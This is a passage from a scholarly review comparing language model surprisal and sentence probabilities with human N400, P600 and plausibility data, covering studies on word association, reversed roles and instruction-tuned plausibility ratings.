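Each regression also controlled for word frequency and for the number of similarly spelled words. The figures below are test statistics, equal to twice the gain in log-likelihood:

| Predictor | Gain on its own | Gain when added to GPT-3 surprisal |
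|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 surprisal | 126.6 | |
| Plausibility rating | 114.5 | 1.9 |
| Similarity to context (fastText) | 49.1 | 0.4 |
| Cloze probability | 31.6 | not reported |
| Similarity to context (GloVe) | 30.6 | 0.4 |

Surprisal was the best single predictor, and adding similarity or plausibility to it did not significantly improve the fit. Cloze and similarity together left much unexplained, and adding plausibility to them improved the fit by 60 or 70, depending on the embedding. The researchers concluded that the effects of expectancy, plausibility and relatedness to the best completion can all be reduced to word predictability, if it is measured well enough. A single process of preactivation would then be the simplest explanation of the N400.

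### Does the reduction hold?

The evidence favours surprisal over plausibility, but less strongly than the table suggests. Plausibility adds 1.9 to surprisal, and surprisal adds 14 to plausibility, for a combined total of 128.5. Either measure could account for the remaining 113 or so, because the two correlated at 0.85 across these sentences, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. The result is consistent with a brain that responds to probability, but also with one that responds mostly to plausibility, with GPT-3's probabilities standing in for people's judgements.

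The claim is weakest on relatedness. GPT-3's surprisal predicted a larger N400 for words such as "incorrect" than readers showed. To test whether surprisal left out an effect of relatedness, the researchers added a measure of how similar each ending was to the best completion. This improved the fit by 4.0 with GloVe and 4.3 with fastText, which is significant at the 5 per cent level before correction for the number of tests (p = 0.044 and 0.039) but not after it (p = 0.19 and 0.18). When they excluded the best completions, the gains rose to 5.0 and 5.7, but again were significant only before correction. Correction guards against false positives, but the researchers conclude that there is no further effect, and a stricter correction makes that conclusion easier to reach. A modest extra effect of relatedness seems at least as likely as none. The researchers acknowledge the uncertainty and reply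 that even a separate effect would require readers to have activated the best completion, or its meaning, in advance.

The measures compared with surprisal were also flawed. At least 35 people completed each sentence beginning, and a mean cloze of 2.3 per cent is less than one answer in 35. Cloze was therefore zero or close to it for three of the four types of ending, too coarse to reflect most of the differences in the N400. GloVe and fastText agreed almost perfectly on how similar two single words were (a correlation of 0.98), but their measures of similarity to the context correlated at only 0.66, although both were meant to measure the same thing. Even so, cloze, fastText similarity and plausibility together reached a gain of about 123, close to the 126.6 of surprisal alone. GPT-3 surprisal has a real but modest advantage, since it did about as well alone as the other three measures combined.

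The better fit shows that GPT-3's probabilities contain information about the N400 that cloze scores and averaged word vectors lack, but it doesn't show that the brain has a single process that computes probabilities. GPT-3 learned to use anything in the text that helps predict the next word, including which words tend to occur together and which events are plausible. Its surprisal therefore combines the factors that the rival accounts separate, and a brain with separate processes for association and prediction could lead to the same regression result.

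The researchers consider a single process the simplest account compatible with their data, but they say two processes are also compatible in principle. They also note that GPT-3 learned only from text, whereas the N400 also responds to pictures, faces and gestures. They argue that evidence for a separate similarity process would have to be an effect of similarity that predictability can't explain. Their main candidate for such an effect comes from sentences with reversed roles, such as "The hearty meal was devouring". Krieger and colleagues have since found that surprisal from transformers does not fully capture the role of association.

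### Better measures of association

Semantic association might compete better with surprisal if it were measured better. Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*, tested how much the measure matters. They used EEG and self-paced reading data from 56 people who read Dutch texts of about 600 words, and they calculated association in ten ways. Some versions averaged word2vec vectors, which resemble those of fastText, over all earlier words or only the content words. Others used a sentence embedding, a single vector from a network trained to represent a whole passage. The context ranged from one content word to everything before the critical word. Every regression also included word probability, averaged over four GPT models.

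The estimated effect of a word's association with its context on the N400 depended on how the context was embedded. With sentence embeddings, words less associated with the context had larger N400s, as in earlier studies. With averages over all words, those words had smaller N400s, and with averages over content words the effect was close to zero. The researchers suspect that averaging over a long text dilutes the informative words, and that earlier studies avoided this problem because they used single sentences. In one of the texts, a fairy tale about a dragon king, the sentence embedding captured the link between "dragon" and the story, but none of the averages did.

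The researchers call sentence embeddings promising, but their statistics give this only weak support. A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, here no effect of association against some effect. The Bayes factors favoured no effect in eighteen of the twenty regressions (ten for the N400 and ten for reading times). The other two, both with sentence embeddings, favoured an effect so weakly that the researchers classify the evidence as anecdotal. One of these was for reading times and went in an unexpected direction, with people reading more strongly associated words more slowly. So far, then, there is little evidence from long natural texts that association affects the N400 once the regression includes probability. But a study that used only one of the ten measures could have reported an effect in either direction, so the failure of GloVe and fastText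 in *Strong Prediction* is weak evidence about association itself.

### Change in a network's internal state

Another alternative still involves prediction but does not use the probability of the exact word. As a network processes a sentence, each word changes the pattern of numbers in its layers. If that pattern represents what the sentence means so far, the size of the change measures how much the word has altered the meaning, and the N400 may reflect this "update". The update can differ from surprisal, since an unexpected synonym, such as "sofa" for "couch", hardly changes the meaning.

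The first models of this kind could handle only highly simplified sentences. Lindborg and Rabovsky (2021), in *Meaning in brains and machines*, extended the idea to natural sentences by measuring the change in GPT-2's activations. Across one quantitative and four qualitative experiments, these changes corresponded to several N400 effects but not all of them. Michaelov and Bergen reached much the same conclusion about surprisal.

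Rabovsky and Lopopolo later analyzed both measures together, using updates from the Sentence Gestalt model, a neural network model of sentence comprehension, and surprisal from a language model. Each predicted the N400 even after controlling for the other, and readers with a stronger effect of one tended to have a weaker effect of the other. When they compared explanations for each reader, the most common was either the update alone or the two together, and clearly not surprisal alone. This is the most direct evidence that the N400 reflects more than the probability of the next word. It also raises a problem for all the group-level regressions above, because a predictor that fits best on average may describe few individual readers.

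### Surprisal with earlier sentences included

Most of these studies calculated surprisal from a single sentence, although people in an experiment have usually read other sentences before it. *Contextualized Representations from LLMs Explain Unique Variance in Language Processing* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combined eight English datasets with 492 participants and calculated surprisal twice for each critical noun, once from its sentence alone and once with all the sentences the participant had already seen. It used two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (both 2024).

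Sentence-only surprisal explained much that cloze did not, with test statistics of 374 for Llama and 381 for Qwen. Including the earlier sentences raised these to 396 and 401. When the regression included both versions of surprisal, each made its own contribution, and the version with wider context added 21 for Llama and 32 for Qwen. The earlier text therefore matters, but most of what surprisal captures comes from the sentence itself. If readers used earlier sentences exactly as these models do, the sentence-only version should have added nothing. Its contribution may mean that people give distant text less weight than a model that can consult every earlier word.

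## Word association, reversed roles and the P600

In ordinary text, a word related to its context is usually also a likely next word, so ordinary text can't easily show which of the two properties the N400 responds to. Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2019) pulled them apart in a German experiment with 26 people, who read the equivalents of these passages:

- John entered the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu.
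- John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu.
- John entered the apartment. Before long, he opened the menu.

On scales from 1 to 7, raters found "menu" closely related to "restaurant" (6.32) but not to "apartment" (1.56). They found the first passage, in which John has just entered the restaurant, plausible (6.28) and the other two implausible (2.42 and 1.93). Only the apartment passage evoked a larger N400 at "menu" than the first passage did. The passage in which John has left the restaurant raised the P600 instead. If the N400 measured how unexpected a word is, that passage should have evoked a larger N400 too.

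### Reversed roles

Something similar happens when a sentence assigns the wrong roles to the right words. These examples come from experiments by Kim and Osterhout (2005) and Chow and colleagues (2016):

| Sentence | Sensible version | Readers' response to the last word |
|---|---|---|
| The hearty meal was devouring | "devoured" | Larger P600, same N400 |
| The dusty tabletop was devouring | The meal was "devoured" | Larger N400 |
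| The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served | "which customer the waitress had served" | Larger P600, same N400 |
| The secretary confirmed which readers the author had hired | "which illustrator the author had hired" | Larger N400 |

Meals are associated with devouring and waitresses with serving, and the N400 stays small in those sentences even though the events they describe make no sense. *Category Mistakes Electrified* reports another case, "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam", where "eat" raised the P600 but not the N400.

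People notice the reversal when they have time. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2020) reports that in the waitress experiment, the cloze probability of a verb was on average 0.233 higher with the nouns in the right order than with them reversed. The N400 did not show this difference.

### Retrieval, integration or prediction error

On one account, the N400 reflects integration, which means combining a word's meaning with the sentence so far. Reversed roles are a problem for this account, because "devouring" should be hard to combine with "meal" and so produce a large N400. Its defenders therefore proposed that people process a sentence in more than one stream. As Aurnhammer, Crocker and Brouwer (2023) describe these theories in *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension*, a semantic stream takes the content words and builds the most plausible event from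 them, ignoring grammar. "The javelin has the athletes thrown" (the word order is Dutch) is then first understood as athletes throwing a javelin, so the N400 stays small. This explanation works less well for "menu", because no reordering of "John left the restaurant" makes it sensible for him to open one.

In Brouwer and colleagues' Retrieval-Integration theory, the N400 reflects lexical retrieval alone, and the P600 reflects integration. Brouwer and Hoeks (2013), in *A time and place for language comprehension*, define retrieval as activating the knowledge associated with a word in long-term memory. This differs from cue-based retrieval, in which readers recover earlier words of the sentence from working memory. "Restaurant" makes the meaning of "menu" easy to retrieve whether John has entered or left the restaurant, so the N400 is small in both cases. The effort of working out why someone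 who has left a restaurant is opening a menu raises the P600. In a computer implementation of the theory, each word triggers one round of retrieval and one of integration, and the simulated N400 and P600 are the amounts by which activation changes in the two corresponding layers.

The strongest evidence for this division comes from *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021). The study placed a related or unrelated clause between a verb and its object, and the clause did not affect whether the object suited the verb. The related clause still reduced the N400 to the object but did not change the P600. A pure integration account has trouble explaining this, but a mixed account does not. Rabovsky and Lopopolo's work on sentence-meaning updates suggests that retrieval alone doesn't fully explain the N400 either.

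A third account treats the N400 as prediction error. In predictive coding, a general theory of the brain, each level of processing predicts the activity of the level below, and any activity it fails to predict travels back up to correct the higher level. Nour Eddine, Brothers and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind for single words, in which the N400 is the total error at the levels that represent words and their meanings. *Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026) reports that the model explains a varied set of effects from controlled experiments. It also reports that a 2026 extension to natural reading, which Nair co-authored, predicts reading data about as well as language models of similar size. The account can explain the menu example if the brain predicts features of meaning rather than particular words, since "restaurant" would then activate many of the features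 of "menu" in advance.

In their September 2026 review, *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, Copeland and Payne judge that the effects of context on the N400 fit predictive coding, while some other effects of predictability are hard to reconcile with it. Michaelov and colleagues consider GPT-3's success with the N400 highly compatible with predictive coding, partly because language models are trained to minimise the surprisal of the next word. This connection is fairly loose, because a prediction error about meaning and the surprisal of a particular word should differ in the cases above.

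### Three German experiments and three German models

Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, tested surprisal on three such cases by reanalysing the menu experiment, the experiment by Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, and a third in which a short story mentioned the critical word several times beforehand. The examples below keep German word order.

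| Experiment | Sentences | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe (40 people) | Yesterday "sharpened" or "ate" the lumberjack, before he "the wood stacked" or "the movie watched", the axe | Larger after "ate", and also larger after "movie" | Larger after "ate" only |
| Menu (26 people) | John "entered the restaurant", "left the restaurant" or "entered the apartment" | Larger after "apartment" only | Larger after "left", and after "apartment" once corrected |
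| Tourist (30 people) | Then "dismissed", "weighed" or "signed" the lady the tourist | No difference | Grows from "dismissed" to "weighed" to "signed" |

In the menu experiment, the N400 after "apartment" was so strong that it lasted into the later time window and hid the positive wave there. To correct for this overlap, the researchers estimated separate effects of plausibility and association on the voltage, and then held association constant.

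Because the two components follow different patterns, a single number such as surprisal could have matched at most one of them. The researchers calculated surprisal with GerPT-2 (2020, 176 million parameters), GerPT-2 large (876 million) and LeoLM (2023, 13 billion), a version of Llama 2 trained further on German. LeoLM was trained on about thirty times as much German text as the other two.

Their main method was the regression-based ERP. Take one reader, one electrode and one moment, say 400 milliseconds after the critical word appears. Every sentence supplies a voltage and a surprisal value, and a regression draws the best straight line through them:

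$$\text{voltage} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{surprisal} + \varepsilon$$

For every reader, electrode and moment, the researchers replaced each measured voltage with the value on the line. They then averaged the results for each type of sentence, which gives the brain wave readers would show if only surprisal mattered. As an invented example, suppose that the line is 2 − 0.3 × surprisal, and that "menu" has an average surprisal of 6 bits after "entered the restaurant", 9 after "left" and 12 after "apartment". The reconstructed voltages are 0.2, −0.7 and −1.6 microvolts. Surprisal would then predict a larger N400 after "left" than after "entered", but real readers showed no difference.

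Surprisal predicted the results of the axe experiment fairly well. LeoLM and GerPT-2 large reproduced most of the N400 pattern, although LeoLM showed hardly any effect of the clause when the verb was "sharpened". They also reproduced the larger P600 after "ate". But their surprisal was higher after the movie than after the stacked wood, which predicted a small P600 difference that did not occur. GerPT-2 got the order of the N400s right and predicted almost no P600 differences.

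Results in the menu experiment differed by model size. LeoLM's surprisal for "menu" was clearly higher after "left" than after "entered", which predicted an N400 difference that readers did not show. GerPT-2's surprisal was almost the same in both cases, matching the readers' N400. GerPT-2 large fell in between, and none of the three models reproduced the P600. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as functional Explanation of ERPs*, had found the same contrast between LeoLM and a different German GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They point out that the small model matched the N400 because it did not capture what people do after leaving restaurants.

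In the tourist story, the two larger models predicted an N400 difference that did not occur. All three models predicted a larger P600 after both odd verbs, but not the further increase from "weighed" to "signed". LeoLM's average surprisal was highest after "weighed", probably because the story was about a heavy suitcase, the obvious thing to weigh, which left little probability for "tourist".

Krieger and colleagues conclude that language model surprisal does not consistently capture either the N400 or the P600, because word association distorts it, especially in smaller models. They propose that the P600 is a better index than the N400 of true surprisal, meaning the surprisal of an ideal predictor that knows how the world works.

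The first conclusion is well supported for these models. The claim of contamination needs qualifying, because association can be a legitimate reason to expect a word. In the menu experiment, 13 per cent of people in the cloze test supplied "menu" after "left the restaurant", against 0.8 per cent after "entered the apartment". A model that gives "menu" a lower surprisal in the first case matches their responses. The axe example is better evidence of contamination, because the clause about wood hardly changed the cloze probability (67 against 64 per cent after "sharpened", and 0.8 per cent either way after "ate").

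The evidence on the P600 is weaker. The corrected P600 data for the menu experiment contain only what plausibility ratings could predict, so that experiment in effect tested the models against plausibility. The researchers hypothesise that better models will fit the P600 better, but this held in only two of the three experiments. In the tourist experiment, the smallest model had the best overall fit.

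### Why surprisal did better in earlier work

These results seem to contradict the claim, based on GPT-3, that surprisal accounts for the main N400 effects. Most of the conflict comes from differences in the test sentences. In the GPT-3 experiment, the endings related to the best completion were also plausible, and the implausible endings were unlikely under any theory. No ending was both absurd and closely related to its context, which is the kind of ending for which the N400 does not follow expectation.

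The result also depends on the method of analysis. Krieger and colleagues ran the kind of regression that Michaelov and colleagues had used, which tests only whether surprisal improves the overall fit. Surprisal significantly improved the fit for the N400 in eight of nine cases, the exception being GerPT-2 with the tourist. But it did not correctly predict which sentences would differ.

The difference in language probably explains little, since readers of Dutch and English also show a small N400 to reversed roles. Model size may matter, but a larger model should not make surprisal a better predictor of the N400. GPT-3 has thirteen times as many parameters as LeoLM and presumably knows more about restaurants, so its N400 predictions in the menu experiment should be at least as wrong as LeoLM's. Nobody has shown this, because the German comparison stopped at 13 billion parameters.

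### Dividing surprisal in two

Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, keep surprisal as the measure of total effort but split it between the two components. They propose that readers first form a shallow representation, which takes in only part of the input and leans towards what they expected, and then move on to what the text really says. If $x$ is the word on the page, $c$ the context and $w$ a word the reader might take it for, then

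$$p_\lambda(w \mid c, x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda d(w,x)}\; p_0(w \mid c)}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda d(v,x)}\; p_0(v \mid c)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the reader's prior expectation, for which the researchers use GPT-2 (2019), and $d$ is the distance between two words in spelling and meaning. The sum below the line runs over every word $v$ that the reader might see there, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets the depth of processing. At zero the reader ignores the input, and as it grows the reader settles on the actual word. Shallow surprisal $A$ is the relative entropy between the shallow representation and the prior, and deep surprisal $B$ is the rest:

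$$A = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_\lambda \,\|\, p_0], \qquad B = -\log p_0(x \mid c) - A$$

The N400 should be proportional to $A$ and the P600 to $B$.

One of their examples is "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing", followed by "antidote" or "hearse". Suppose the prior gives "anecdote" a probability of 0.5 and the other two words 0.001 each, so both have a surprisal of 9.97 bits. Suppose also that $\lambda$ is 1, and that the distance between "anecdote" and "antidote" is 2 and between all other pairs of words 10. A reader who sees "antidote" will at first take it for "anecdote" with 98.5 per cent probability. This is close to what the reader expected, so $A$ is about 1 bit and $B$ about 9. A reader who sees "hearse" has no likely word nearby to mistake it for, so $A$ is 9.3 bits and $B$ is 0.7. Real readers showed an N400 to "hearse", and a smaller N400 together with a P600 to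 "antidote".

The same explanation applies to reversed roles, because the distance measure treats swapping two words as a small change. The reader first interprets the sentence as a sensible one about a waitress serving a customer, so the N400 stays small. The reader later corrects this interpretation, which raises the P600.

The researchers simulated seven published studies and reproduced most of the patterns, including the contrast between the meal and the tabletop. They also tested single trials from three experiments. Shallow surprisal significantly predicted the N400 in all three. Deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two, and ordinary surprisal predicted it in none. Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 only slightly better than ordinary surprisal did, with test statistics of −2.17, −2.60 and −7.32 compared with −2.10, −1.80 and −6.71.

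The simulation went wrong on the waitress sentences, where it produced a sizeable N400 that readers did not show. Li and Futrell attribute this to GPT-2, which gives reversed sentences too high a probability, so too many of them stay uncorrected in the shallow representation. That explanation is reasonable, but the theory can also be adjusted somewhat to fit the data. The researchers chose $\lambda$ separately for each study by looking at the simulated pattern, with values from 0.6 to 2. They obtained the candidate corrections by prompting GPT-3, and one of the worked examples in the prompt, "The hearty meal was devouring", came from one of the simulated studies. Other ways of generating candidates gave similar results.

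The formula has no term for association. When a related word evokes a smaller N400, as "page" does where readers expect "book", the simulation reproduces this effect through GPT-2's probabilities. It therefore relies on the same sensitivity to association that Krieger and colleagues regard as a defect. The axe experiment would be a good test, because the clause about wood reduced the N400 even though no small correction turns eating an axe into a sensible event.

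### Do language models notice who did what to whom?

If readers' first response ignores roles because it depends on which words tend to occur together, a system trained only to predict words might ignore them too. Ettinger tested BERT (2018) on the waitress sentences. It could tell the two orders apart but was less sensitive to the difference than people are in a cloze test.

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) compared models with readers' first response more systematically. It tested versions of GPT-2 (2019), BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) on the waitress, meal and illustrator sentences. If surprisal behaved like the N400, it would rise only when "readers" replaced "illustrator". But *(Un)likely words in context* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that verb surprisal rose in all three kinds of sentence for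 every model except the smallest GPT-2. It rose most when "devouring" replaced "devoured", a change that does not affect the N400. This fits the earlier finding that surprisal is too sensitive to the form of a verb.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on a model's internal representation of the verb. It could tell plausible sentences from implausible ones at better than chance, with the largest improvement in the middle and late layers. They also examined the attention head that gave most weight to the subject when the model predicted the verb. In the smallest GPT-2, this head gave 0.53 of its weight to the subject and 0.18 to the object in sensible waitress sentences, and 0.53 and 0.19 in reversed ones. So the head distinguished the subject from the object, even though this model's surprisal did not consistently respond to their roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did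 what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some attention heads in four models also reliably captured the roles, but that this information had less influence on the models' overall representation of a sentence than it has on people's.

Readers may be more sensitive to reversed roles than the N400 suggests. In *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing*, Lee (2025) combined behavioural, brain and developmental experiments and concluded that people generally represent the roles in the context correctly. Errors tend to arise later, when people must integrate a new word without having had a strong expectation of what it would be. If so, researchers who tried to match word statistics to people's apparent insensitivity to roles may have been looking at the wrong stage of human processing.

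Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz (2025), in *When Men Bite Dogs*, had 26 people read Turkish sentences such as "the men bit the dog" one word at a time and judge whether the event was plausible. Reversing the roles did not reliably slow readers at the verb, and they wrongly accepted about a quarter of the reversed sentences. Surprisal at the verb did not reliably rise in two Turkish versions of GPT-2 either, but it rose clearly in a Turkish version of LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters (2024). The smaller GPT-2 models also predicted the reading times better.

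LLaMA-3 in Turkish and LeoLM in German thus differ from readers in the same way, with surprisal that rises at an absurdity people's first reaction does not reflect. Both models are small by 2026 standards. A stronger model would presumably assign even higher surprisal to the biting men and the departed diner's menu, which would bring it closer to people's considered judgement and further from their N400.

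## Sentence probability compared with human plausibility ratings

A plausibility rating is a considered judgement of a whole sentence, so it tests a language model differently from an N400 or a reading time. To make the comparison, researchers need a single number for the sentence. The usual choice is its log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_i \log P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

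Each term is a token's surprisal with the sign reversed. The table below uses invented surprisals and treats each word as one token.

| Sentence | Surprisals (bits) | Log-probability | Divided by length | With a milder length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | 3 + 10 + 9 + 2 + 7 | −31 | −6.2 | −20.6 |
| The laptop bought the teacher | 3 + 11 + 13 + 2 + 12 | −41 | −8.2 | −27.2 |
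| The teacher bought the laptop from a shop in town | 31 + 4 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 3 | −50 | −5.0 | −24.0 |

No token has a probability above 1, so extra words can only lower a sentence's total log probability. The long sensible sentence therefore scores below the short absurd one. Dividing the total by the number of tokens corrects for length. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) uses a milder correction, dividing by ((5 + n)/6)<sup>0.8</sup> for a sentence of n tokens.

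Rare words also lower the score. "Tuvalu" is rarer in text than "France", so a sentence about Tuvalu will usually score below the same sentence about France. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) uses SLOR, which subtracts the words' unigram log-probabilities from the sentence's log-probability and divides by length, giving the average pointwise mutual information of the words. A sentence's probability also depends on how likely its message is and whether its wording is grammatical, a distinction that *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) formalises. A likely message with a grammatical slip can score below a strange message without one.

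No such correction can make up for what people leave out of their writing. Breathing is among the most common events, but people rarely mention it because it is obvious (*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, 2026).

### Impossible events and unlikely events

Comparing two sentences with the same words avoids most of the trouble with length and frequency. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) did this in *Event knowledge in large language models*, with pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They tested BERT (2018), GPT-2 XL (2019), RoBERTa (2019), GPT-J (2021) and, in a later version of the paper, MPT with 30 billion parameters (2023). A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher score, and people got it right if their average rating for that sentence was higher.

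| Plausible and implausible version | Implausible event | Pairs | People | Five models, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | Mostly impossible | 128 | 100% | 96% (93–98) |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | Unlikely | 395 | 99% | 89% (86–93) |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | Unlikely | 38 | 100% | 85% (79–89) |
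| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | Unlikely | 129 | 95% | 78% (74–84) |

The models nearly always ranked a plausible event above an impossible one, but they did worse when the alternative was merely unlikely. Their accuracy was 18 percentage points lower on the nanny pairs than on the laptop pairs, compared with 5 points lower for people. The laptop pairs have an obvious cue, since laptops can't buy anything, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. The models also did worse on the award and battle pairs, where both sentences have a person acting on a thing. MPT, the largest model, had the smallest gap, with 97 per cent on the laptop pairs and 84 per cent on the nanny pairs.

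People scored perfectly on the laptop pairs partly because the researchers kept only participants who rated the plausible versions at least one point higher. Some labels are also debatable. People rated "The dentist assisted the orderly" above the reverse, which was labeled plausible. But four of the five models also scored "The trainee taught the craftsman" above "The craftsman taught the trainee", although people clearly found the second more plausible.

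A model's score for a single sentence is a poor estimate of its plausibility, even if the same model ranks most pairs correctly. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people rated the plausible laptop-type sentences 0.78 higher on average than the implausible ones, while the models scored them 0.19 higher. For the nanny pairs, the differences were 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models. When the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56.

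None of these experiments directly compared an impossible event with an unlikely one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, using models that included Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo (all 2024). One item begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", and its endings include "guest", which is unlikely, and "medication", which is impossible but closely related to the topic. On English pairs of this kind, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The models did better when the impossible word was unrelated to the context, such as "stamp". The Mandarin results were similar.

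Word association also distorted surprisal in the German menu experiment. Here, the frequency of the two words affected the models' accuracy as well. The English test had only 154 pairs. Every impossible sentence in it gave an inanimate thing a role that needs a living one, so the result may not extend to events that break physical laws.

A model may represent the distinction internally even if its probabilities don't reflect it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for it in the models' internal activations. They compared sentences about events such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and "yesterday" (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations at the final full stop of one sentence from those of its partner, and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in the model's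 internal space. They then classified new pairs by which sentence lay further along that direction.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did. This held even for items designed to mislead, including some from the same source as the cure sentences. So the models contain information about possibility that their sentence probabilities reflect poorly. However, the researchers used labelled examples to find the directions, and they have only preliminary evidence that the models use them when producing text.

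Human ratings also lose information at the bottom of the scale. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated both as having almost no chance of happening.

### Log-probabilities against direct questions

Many language models are instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions, and researchers can ask such a model how plausible a sentence is. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared this method with sentence probability on the laptop, nanny and award pairs. They used the 7-billion-parameter base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT (all 2023). Of their four prompts, one asked for a choice between two sentences, one asked for a rating from 1 to 7, and two asked a yes-or-no question in different wordings.

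Log-probabilities gave similar results in all six models, which were correct on 93 to 97 per cent of the laptop pairs and 71 to 82 per cent of the nanny pairs. Instruction tuning rarely helped, and it lowered Mistral's score on the nanny pairs from 82 to 73 per cent. Results from prompts were erratic. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt, while the instruction-tuned Mistral reached 84 per cent on the nanny pairs when asked to choose between two sentences but 61 per cent when asked for ratings. Log-probabilities were therefore more dependable, though a well-chosen prompt could give a higher score. A prompt also tests whether the model can interpret the question and answer in the required form.

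This conclusion may hold only for small models, because stronger ones answer direct questions more reliably. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) asked GPT-4 (2023) for twenty ratings per sentence on four sets of experimental materials. When the prompt included examples suited to each set, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.92. Ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. GPT-4 could filter out implausible sentences but was not precise enough to check whether two sentences were equally plausible.

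In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested finer grades of plausibility with sets of four sentences. One set began with "A goalie is catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field" and replaced the goalie with a referee, then a hockey player, then a ballerina, each meant to be less plausible than the last. Eight psycholinguistics students sorted 120 such sentences into the four grades. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.530 between GPT-5.1 (2025) and the students, and 0.529 among the students themselves. Of six models, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) passed the test for standing in for a human rater. The third grade, the hockey player's, was the hardest. The best model got 57 per cent of these sentences right, and the students also disagreed most about them.

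GPT-5.1 had time to reason, and its prompt required it to argue for both a higher and a lower grade before deciding. Its agreement with the students is therefore evidence about considered judgements, and only weak evidence about the first few hundred milliseconds of reading.

### When the context makes a sentence implausible

Plausibility often depends on the previous sentence. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues gave the same six models 100 items like this one:

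- The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween. The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail.
- Anna was definitely a very cute child. The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail.

The word "beak" makes sense after the first opening but not after the second. The models gave the critical word a higher probability after the helpful opening in 90 to 99 per cent of items, averaging about 95 per cent. When the researchers scored the whole second sentence, the figure fell to between 76 and 84 per cent. That is still well above chance (50 per cent), but many oddities that showed up in the critical word's probability did not show up in the sentence's.

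The loss comes from the words after "beak". Once a beak has appeared, a yellow tail is much easier to predict, whatever came before. In some cases the models gave the later words an even higher probability after the unhelpful opening, which partly offset the penalty for "beak". A sentence's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its words, so it can obscure an absurdity at a single word.

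### Choosing between two readings in Turkish

Plausibility also helps people choose between two meanings of the same sentence. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used Turkish sentences such as "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong". Either person could have run away, but the model has more reason to. World knowledge favoured the main noun (here the bodyguard) in half of the 40 test sentences and the other noun in the rest. After each sentence, 86 native speakers answered a "who" question by choosing one of the two nouns.

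Karakaş had each language model score two short continuations, one for each reading, rather than answer the same question. The continuation with the higher average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice.

| | Chose the main noun when plausibility favoured it | Chose the main noun when plausibility favoured the other noun | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
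| Turkish GPT-2 (2024) | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Turkish DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5 billion parameters (2025) | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters (2025), 20 sentences only | 70% | 90% | −20 |

People's choices followed plausibility closely, but none of the models' choices shifted significantly. For the two smaller models, this is fairly good evidence of a difference from people, since twenty sentences per condition would probably have been enough to detect a shift as large as the human one. Qwen3 had only ten sentences per condition, so even a change from three choices to seven would not have been significant (p = 0.18).

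Qwen3's log-probabilities differed reliably between the conditions, but in the wrong direction. The difference was about 5.7 nats per token, a factor of roughly 300 in probability. This is very large for a subtle cue, so the wording of the continuations may have mattered more than their plausibility.

The subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is therefore too broad. Karakaş acknowledges leaving out the strongest models for Turkish, some of which were too large to run. No one appears to have tested stronger models on these sentences since.

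### Sentences that mislead people

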